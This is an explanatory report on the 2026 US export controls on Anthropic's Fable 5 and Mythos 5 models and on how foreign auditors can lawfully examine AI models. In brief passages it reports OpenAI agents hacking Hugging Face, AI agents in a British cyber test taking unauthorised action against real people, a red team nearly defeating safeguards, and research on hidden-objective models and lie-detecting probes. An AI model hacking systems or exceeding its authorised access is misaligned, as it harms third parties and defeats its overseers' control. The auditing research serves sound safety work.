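In his letter, Lutnick raised the fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. A senior official also said that Anthropic's response to the reported weakness had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). This may well explain why officials lost patience with the company, but it does much less to explain why a permanent resident could lawfully use the model when a colleague on a work visa could not.

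A third explanation is that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

Tech Policy Press distinguishes two approaches to restricting models. A government can restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if attackers could get that ability elsewhere. The second approach is broader and easier to administer. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

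That argument is good for weights but weaker for a model on Anthropic's servers, which the company switched off within hours. Hackers might have done damage in the meantime, and a competitor might have collected enough answers to train an imitation, but the government was better able to start with a request or a short pause than it would have been with a leaked file.

Anthropic used the first approach to defend itself. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. If that finding is correct, shutting off Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people could repeat the test.

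Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

### Criticism from experts and Congress

The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* reports that by 15 June, more than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. People who defend computer systems had lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers do.

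Other critics thought the order would drive customers away from American AI. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that businesses and governments will turn to models they can download, many of them Chinese. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing, though it gave Z.ai a strong selling point.

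Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff there were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The relevant figure is the share on temporary visas, which must be a good deal lower.

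On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had compared the two models with others on the market. They also asked whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before ordering it to act, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick issued the first exemptions that day.

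Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can send an is-informed letter without formal agreement from the departments that review licence applications.

Kessler's answer is reasonable for the military-intelligence power, which has no such requirement, but it doesn't address the emerging-technology power, the other one Commerce cited. If Commerce needed that power to justify a worldwide order, it also needed to follow the process Congress requires for its use.

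Committee members also asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said another part of Commerce had assessed the risk, and mentioned CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

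### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking for the order to be set aside. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it has developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and had built its platform around it.

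Legion argues that Commerce went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, partly because giving someone access to a hosted model does not release the model. It also invokes the sanctions statute's protection for informational materials. The second argument has a weakness, since Commerce did not rely on the sanctions statute when it issued the order.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported since. A judge could dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute to decide. Legion could reply that the government should not escape review by withdrawing an order it might issue again, and Lutnick expressly left open further changes in his second letter. But Legion would have to persuade the court that it was reasonably likely to face another such order.

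The case also faces an obstacle in the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions made under it from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. Judges can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but those are harder to win than a claim that the agency reasoned badly. Developers therefore cannot count on this case to settle whether Commerce can do the same thing again.

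### What happened to outside evaluators

Foreign evaluators almost certainly lost access to both models on 12 June, although no public record confirms this for each evaluator. A foreign government's testing body is a foreign person, so the order covered it. Anthropic also says it suspended the models for all users and mentions no exception for testers.

The evidence on whether Britain's AI Security Institute kept its access to the models is indirect. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before their launch. She described the models as unavailable worldwide but did not say whether the institute could still use them. Theo Bearman, a researcher at a separate think tank, was more definite. The Stack quotes his view that the institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses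 while the ban lasted.

This was a loss because the institute had already found problems with Fable 5. On launch day, the head of its red team, which tries to defeat a model's safeguards, announced substantial progress towards a general way around them. The government's own testers at CAISI helped with the repair by testing Anthropic's improvements before the models returned, but the foreign team, which knew the model well, was apparently shut out.

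The British government asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The request seems to have covered British access in general. There is no public sign of a narrower request for the institute alone, which might have been easier to grant.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the clearest case of a foreign body losing promised access. Anthropic had invited it to join Project Glasswing before the order, then told it that it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA had not yet started testing. There seems to be no public record of what happened to private auditors or university researchers outside the United States.

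None of these foreign bodies appears to have been among the partners exempted on 26 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all the exempted partners were American, and Anthropic also described them as US organisations. Commerce does not seem to have published the annex, so outsiders cannot check every name. Under the exemption, an Indian citizen employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but an American employed by the British institute probably could not use it for the institute's work.

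Commerce had named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not older models, and some organisations kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. The Next Web names two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos. The British institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and might have been able to keep studying it, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

The Next Web reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than two months after Commerce withdrew the controls. Withdrawing an export control makes access lawful again, but the developer still has to agree to provide it.

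### The June executive order and trusted partners

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The procedure has three main steps:

1. The National Security Agency and other agencies write a classified test of hacking ability, which determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
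2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer may work with the government to choose those partners.

Tom's Hardware notes the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or advance approval. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government would review only models with a marked increase in hacking ability, and that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

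The third step matters most to a foreign evaluator. The purposes of early access, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), are to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. An auditor who tests safeguards could reasonably fit the first purpose, but a scholar studying how a model represents grammar probably could not and would have to wait for the general release.

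The letter to Anthropic made this arrangement look less voluntary. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic received the letter even though it had given the government an early look at the model and worked with it to reduce the risks. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know that if they do not follow the route in the executive order, BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

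Later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had previewed the models to the government and told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether officials approved each partner or only saw the list.

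Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the GPT-5.6 release as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but the two cases differ legally. Anthropic would have needed a licence to add a foreign auditor. OpenAI described a government request, and no licence requirement for its models has come to light, so it could have added a foreign auditor without breaking export law, though this might have annoyed the government.

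No published version of the repeatable process seems to exist. Graylin and Rosenwasser give 1 August as the deadline for the voluntary framework. In mid-July, Kessler still described the executive order as the current arrangement and predicted more rules. The test for covered models is classified, so officials and developers may have agreed on more than the public can see.

Companies' actions since then do not show a consistent process for giving foreign evaluators access. In late summer, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the British institute before releasing it publicly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, though the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it.

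RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the main fault is the secrecy. It does not object in principle to governments examining models early, and it says there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public. But evaluators need to know who sets the levels of access, what the criteria are, and how to appeal. Under the American arrangement, a foreign auditor cannot even find out whether a forthcoming model is covered.

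### Preparing for another letter

If the developer in the worked case received the same letter about its archived model, it would need a licence to send the weights to the French researcher in Paris or to the British institute. If it accepted Commerce's reading, it would also need a licence to let them send prompts to the model. The Indian researcher's permanent job would not remove the licence requirement, because the June letter had no exemption like the one in the diffusion rule for staff of trusted foreign organisations. The Boston researcher could continue without a licence as a permanent resident.

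A government is less likely to restrict an archived model than a new one, since attackers can usually find something better. But the model's age would not protect it legally, and a government that restricts abilities even when they are available elsewhere could still restrict an old model.

The developer can keep the Boston researcher's study going only if it already knows who its users are. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's own announcement describes no such system and offers the model to users globally, which casts some doubt on that report.

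With only three researchers, the developer can ask the questions it already needs to ask for deemed exports and record the answers when it grants access. It should ask again when a researcher changes jobs or immigration status. Because the government may never send a letter, the developer doesn't need to store copies of everyone's passports.

The records are of little use unless the developer can act on them. Each researcher should have a separate account rather than a shared laboratory password, so that the developer can suspend one person without cutting off the rest. The developer should also keep a list of the fine-tuned copies made from each model, because a letter restricting the original could cover them too.

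A similar order could also cover its own foreign staff. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June for Mythos 5 and until 30 June for Fable 5. If the only engineer who knows how to start the archived model is in the United States on a work visa, the Boston researcher would lose access along with everyone else. At least two people who would be exempt from such an order should know how to run the model.

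Researchers should assume that access could end without warning. They should save prompts, answers, settings and the model version as they work, and run the most important comparisons first. The June letter restricted the models, so researchers could normally keep using answers they had already received. Deciding in advance how much data is enough to publish would also help, because that decision is harder to defend once access has ended partway through an experiment.

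A colleague who is not a foreign person could finish the runs in the United States. The developer should ask BIS before sending the new answers abroad, because Commerce might treat sending them as giving indirect access to the model. Sending a table of final scores would be much easier to justify than sending thousands of raw answers.

A contract cannot guarantee access against a government order, as Legion discovered, but it can specify what happens afterwards. For an archived model, the most useful terms would require the developer to keep the weights and the software that runs them and, once the restriction ends, to extend access by the number of days lost. Researchers whose funding has a fixed end date should ask the funder for similar flexibility.

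The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could name testing bodies and let them finish work already under way. Britain's experience suggests that it is better to ask before a crisis, and that Washington would more readily accept a request limited to safety testers than one for a whole country.

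When a letter arrives, the developer should apply for licences for its foreign researchers straight away, even if it expects the dispute to end soon. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, less than a third of the average time BIS took to process an application in 2025, but Anthropic had hundreds of engineers, a famous product and the attention of Congress to help get them lifted. A letter about an obscure archived model could stay in force much longer.

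## Choosing how a foreign auditor examines the model

Once a developer knows what the law allows, it still has to decide what access to give the researcher. It can answer the researcher's prompts, run experiments on the researcher's behalf, invite the researcher to work on site, use a secure enclave, rely on an allied government's testers, or hand over a copy of the weights. The choice should depend mostly on what the study needs, and studies often don't need a copy of the weights.

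### Prompts through an interface

The developer loads the archived model onto a server, restores its original settings and gives the researcher an account. This is simple but expensive, because a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes and needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A developer might therefore prefer to bring the model back for a week at a time.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to prompt the model. Prompting shows auditors what the model does, lets them invent new tests, and lets them use the same tests on models of any design. It is also enough for a scholar who wants to rerun a published study, as long as the developer hasn't put a new filter in front of the old model.

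Prompting is a poor way to find rare or hidden behaviour. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the results depend on the auditor's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. An auditor who finds nothing may have used the wrong prompts. Prompting has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

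Sometimes the developer's filters, rather than the lack of access to the weights, limit what an auditor can test. The developer can switch the filters off for one account, and an auditor who wants to know what the model itself can do should ask for that first.

The developer can normally see every prompt, which worries auditors because test questions lose their value if they end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. An archived model is no longer being trained, so it can't learn the questions, but the developer's next model could.

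### What deeper access adds

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against prompt-only audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They surveyed what auditors could do with more access but did not measure how much each level of access improves the same audit, which researchers have since begun to do.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to identify the objective. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, but a team that could only prompt the model did not. The training data might explain the first team's success, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights helped.

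In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each audit, they separately varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was.

The first audit used 1,650 small models to estimate whether a model's predictions differed between two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error in the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference between the groups is already present in the model's answers.

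The second audit tested whether the probe could detect a company cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one queried. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing would score 0.5. With only the model's final prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score and then its internal layers raised the probe's average by nearly 0.2.

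This matters for remote audits because a researcher in Paris cannot see what is running on a server in California. The experiment used small models and swapped inputs, so it doesn't prove that activations would expose a company that swapped the whole model. But an auditor who doubts the company's honesty has good reason to ask for more than the model's answers.

The third audit used a probe to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. It covered four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. A probe with no access to the internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. A probe with access to one layer, near the model's output, scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less.

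So a single look inside the model gave the auditor most of the benefit. But the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two models did no better than chance. An auditor who sees a good score on familiar lies could easily conclude, wrongly, that the probe detects lies in general.

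These results are about fixed tasks such as lie detection, where extra layers help little. A researcher who wants to trace how a model arrives at an answer still needs to see many layers.

### Hosted experiments

In a hosted service, the researcher writes a short program that specifies the prompts, the layers to record and any changes to make while the model runs. The developer's software checks that the program doesn't try to copy or display the weights. The servers then run the program and return the measurements the developer has agreed to release. Fine-tuning can work similarly. The researcher uploads training examples, the servers train a private version of the model, and the researcher sends prompts to it.

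The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project led from Northeastern University in Boston, runs a service like this for open models, including one with 405 billion weights. It shows that remote interpretability research on large models is practical. But anyone can download those models, so the project has never had to stop users from extracting the weights, which would be the hard part for a closed model.

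The lie-detection experiment suggests a sensible limit. For each layer, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers before giving it to the probe. For one layer and 3,000 replies, that is 768,000 numbers, or fewer than one for every million weights in the archived model. Nobody could rebuild the model from so few numbers, but the law on larger sets of activations remains unsettled.

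Requiring approval for each measurement can hinder interpretability researchers, who often don't know in advance what they want to measure. They notice something odd and trace it through the network. If each approval takes a week, they will probably stop following up on odd results. The developer could instead approve a broad set of measurements at the start and review only requests that go beyond it.

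### A supervised visit

For a visit, the developer sets up a room with a computer that can reach the model but not the internet. The auditor works there under a logged account, and staff check the notes and results before the auditor takes them away. The auditor can also read internal records and question the people who built the model, which is harder to arrange remotely.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices in summer 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days there. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

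According to Goyal and colleagues, the team could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR states that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Being on site therefore did not give the team access to the model it most needed to test. Before booking a flight, anyone planning to visit an archived model should get a written list of what they may run and read. A few days will usually be enough to check a specific claim, but interpretability research can take months of trial and error.

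A visit also does little to solve the export problem for a foreign researcher, because showing them the weights would still be a deemed export.

### A secure enclave

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. An auditor can use one to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the process has five steps:

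1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides can inspect.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of that software, and each side checks that it matches the version it agreed to.
3. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor sends the questions and the code for the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out. A tool checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
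5. The enclave runs the test, gives the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested GPT-2, an old model, on five questions from a biology dataset. After setup, the test took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). It showed that the software worked, but the model and the questions were already public, so neither side had secrets to protect.

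In the trial that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026, both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, into an enclave with a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip. AVERI, a non-profit auditor, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The trial is evidence about the method, but Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored, so readers cannot use it to judge Gemini's safety.

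The Singapore test is the closest precedent for the worked case because a foreign government body examined a closed American model without receiving the weights or revealing its questions.

The secrecy was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Google could not rebuild Gemini entirely from open-source parts in the time available, so some of its code went unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the chip's signed report, so AVERI had to put a good deal of trust in the company it was hiding its questions from, and an independent cloud company would have been a better host.

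Speed is a minor problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encryption slows an eight-billion-weight model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-weight model by almost nothing. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The archived model's size could be a bigger obstacle, because it would need at least 25 chips with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread over many machines as their next step.

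A foreign auditor's enclave also creates an export problem that ordinary prompting does not, because a developer that can't see the questions or answers can't tell whether an answer contains controlled technology. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, including answers about chemical and nuclear weapons. For a foreign auditor, it would be safer to have a program grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the scores, but nobody could then read the answers to check the grading.

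The developer should check what else the auditor can see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that an earlier enclave design showed evaluators the model's architecture, which may itself be unpublished technology. The developer should also keep the machine in the United States, because putting it in London would mean sending the weights there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also warns that chip makers have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed.

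### Testing by an allied government

Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience testing American models than any other foreign government body. Companies give it access, often before launch, and the institute runs tests in its own computing environment. The institute has described testing seven models over 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. It isolated the models' agents in virtual machines, gave them internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to see what a capable attacker might achieve.

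The institute took the same approach to filters in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. It asked OpenAI's models to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute says in its blog post on the test that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results describe what the model can do without the filters that apply to the public version.

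The institute does not state in its summary whether it held the weights or used the model on OpenAI's servers. Hosted access seems more likely. An agent's commands run on the virtual machines, which can be in Britain while the model runs in the United States. The blog post also gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, which looks like the price of using a hosted model. Either way, an auditor can run this kind of test without the weights, as long as the filters are off.

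Access to new models still depends on American goodwill. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, and AISI announced that they would share access to them. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until US officials had tested them. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, so Mythos 5.1 was more likely withheld because of government pressure than by the company's decision alone.

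Britain got the policy reversed within weeks. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access, but he would not promise that this was permanent. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

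Testing without filters has its own risks. During one of the British institute's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. Before switching off the filters, a developer should ask any tester, American or foreign, how it would contain the model.

Other allied governments have had less access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, for example, waited a long time for Mythos 5. Japan belongs to an international network of AI institutes that meets to agree on testing methods, but membership doesn't include access to models. Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers best practice and shared research findings, which helps Australia learn from British tests but doesn't let it run its own.

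Private auditors have to negotiate with each company. Brundage and colleagues report that METR and Apollo Research, which was founded in London, have had deeper access in pilot projects.

### A copy of the weights

To transfer a copy, the developer checks the recipient, signs an agreement on storage and use, and sends the encrypted file, followed by the decryption key and the software that runs the model. The researcher can then repeat any experiment, follow up odd results and keep the work private from the developer. But the researcher has to find the chips to run the model, and few university departments could do that for one with a trillion weights.

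Developers rarely give outside evaluators a readable copy of a model's weights so that the evaluators can keep their test questions secret. Trask and colleagues know of no case involving a leading model. Evaluators who do work with the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees. Those ties may make it harder for them to criticise the developer, which is a drawback of reserving the best access for insiders.

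*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists security risks drawn from workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security experts. They include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Continued access is hardest to prevent when the evaluator has a copy of the model.

### How a change in export rules would affect each arrangement

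The table covers cases where the researcher is foreign and no waiver or licence exception applies. The middle column uses the ordinary definition of an export, and the last column uses the broader reading in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

| Arrangement | If BIS listed the weights again | If BIS sent a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Probably no licence needed | Licence needed |
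| Hosted experiments | Depends on how much the results reveal | Licence needed |
| Supervised visit | Licence needed to show the visitor the weights | Licence needed |
| Enclave in the United States | Probably no licence needed if it returns only scores | Probably a licence needed |
| Allied institute | Depends on whether it gets prompts or a copy | Licence needed |
| New copy sent abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed |

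If a laboratory in London had lawfully received a copy before the developer got such a letter, it could probably keep using it, because the letter would bind only the developer. The laboratory would still need to check the rules before sharing the copy with foreign staff or sending it elsewhere.

The best argument for transferring copies is that no official can then end a researcher's access overnight. A government would object to transfers for the same reason. A researcher with a ten-year project might reasonably want such lasting access, but for most studies it would be easier to finish quickly and save the results.

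### Choosing testers by nationality

Some developers already limit access by country. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at launch. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by owners in countries where it doesn't sell its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Both limits depend on the organisation, so they would not by themselves exclude a Chinese citizen who works for an American university.

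The case for favouring American testers is that each extra person with access to an unfiltered model increases the risk of dangerous abilities spreading, and that a government can vet and prosecute people more easily at home than abroad. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, there is some value in giving a short head start to the people who fix that software in American hospitals and power stations.

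People in other countries use these models and may be attacked with them, and their governments have to decide whether to believe the companies' claims. If only Americans can test a model, everyone else has to trust an American company or agency. RUSI objects that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in such decisions. British officials have complained of a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

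Foreign testers also know things that American ones don't. For example, Singapore's institute wrote questions about harmful content in Singapore that an auditor in California might not have known to ask.

Making foreign testers wait a few weeks for a new model that is good at hacking seems defensible, because it gives defenders a head start. That argument hardly applies to an archived model, since defenders have already had years to prepare for it. Longer exclusion is much harder to justify, because nationality is a poor guide to whether a tester will keep a model safe. A well-run institute in London is less likely to leak a model than a careless laboratory in Texas. The developer can limit the spread of dangerous abilities more directly by keeping the weights on its own servers and checking each tester's security.

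### An arrangement for each of the three researchers

Suppose the French citizen in Paris wants to study how the archived model represents grammar. Hosted experiments would suit this best, because the researcher needs activations from several layers but not the weights. The experiments will probably run over several months, which makes a visit impractical. The developer should agree a list of layers with the researcher at the start and return averages or small samples rather than complete recordings. It could send a copy of the model without a licence today if its checks find no problem, but one person is unlikely to have the chips to run it.

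Suppose the Indian citizen in London is checking the model for dangerous abilities, using questions that the British institute wants to keep secret. An enclave in the United States that returns only scores would be the best fit. No one has yet shown that an enclave can handle a closed model of this size, so the realistic choice for now is to prompt the model with its filters off, under a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or train on them. Either way, the weights stay out of London, so the institute would not have to worry about a deemed reexport to India if BIS listed the weights again.

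The Chinese citizen in Boston can have the deepest access, because showing the weights to a US permanent resident is not an export. If the study involves searching the whole network for unexpected mechanisms, the developer should let this researcher work directly with the weights on a computer in its secured room, for as many visits as the work takes. A copy to take home would add little to the study, and it could be stolen, or accidentally exported if the researcher carried it abroad. If the researcher only wants to rerun an old set of prompts, an ordinary account is enough.

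## Checking the laws of the researcher's own country

A study that is lawful in the United States may still need permission in the country where the researcher works. Foreign law can also conflict with American controls. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand access to models that the United States may want to restrict. For an ordinary study of an archived American model, EU and British law add fairly few requirements. Chinese law matters mainly to researchers who want to study Chinese models.

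### The EU's export list

The EU's main export-control law, Regulation 2021/821, is known as the dual-use regulation because it covers civilian items that also have military uses. Anyone who sends a listed item out of the EU needs authorisation, and so does anyone who emails listed technology to someone outside the EU or lets them download it.

The current list took effect on 20 November 2026 and does not appear to cover model weights. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from AEB, a company that sells export-control software, the additions include chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, some information-security libraries and technology for gas turbine engines. The previous list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), had no entry for weights among its controls on computer software and technology. Its note on neural computers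 contains the word "weights", but the note refers to machines whose hardware imitates neurons, not to trained models.

The list is also a good guide to international agreements, because it implements the decisions of the main multilateral export-control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers arms and dual-use goods, and the others cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. None of them seems to list model weights.

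Adding model weights to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists would be hard, because its members decide by consensus and Russia, which is a member, has blocked most additions since 2022. Other members have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves and adding them to their own lists. The EU's controls on quantum computers came about this way. A group of allies could do the same for weights, but there is no public sign that they plan to.

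Weights could still be controlled as technology for another item on the EU list. As in the United States, the technology must be "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The EU also exempts published information and "basic scientific research". The American research exclusion depends largely on whether the researchers are free to publish, while the EU exemption depends on whether the work aims at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not mainly at a practical goal. A study of how a model represents grammar would probably qualify for the EU exemption, but a test of whether the model can break into a bank's network probably would not, even if the researcher planned to publish everything.

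Security testers should pay particular attention to entry 4E001, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. If a tester in Paris got a model to write a new hacking tool and emailed the method to a colleague outside the EU, the email might need authorisation. The entry exempts vulnerability disclosure, so the tester could normally report the flaw to the company that has to fix it.

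Unlisted items can also need authorisation, for example if they are meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Some governments go further than the basic EU rule. Flanders and Wallonia, for example, require authorisation if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

EU countries can also keep their own control lists, and other members can require authorisation for the items on them. Lester (2026) summarises the July 2026 compilation of these lists in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. Finland lists high-performance chips, the Netherlands lists chipmaking equipment, and Spain's list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems. Lester mentions no controls on model weights.

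EU export rules depend mostly on where technology goes, not on anyone's nationality. A laboratory in Paris that shows listed technology to an Indian colleague in the next office has not exported it. A limited exception covers technical help to visitors who live outside the EU, if it relates to listed items and certain weapons uses. Sending most listed technology from Paris to Berlin needs no EU authorisation, although the same transfer is a reexport under American law if the technology is subject to the EAR.

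### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. American officials lack this power. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate risks that a very capable model poses across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

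The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, had come into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay the AI Office's powers of investigation and enforcement, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL points out. Some summaries give the wrong impression that it delayed enforcement in general.

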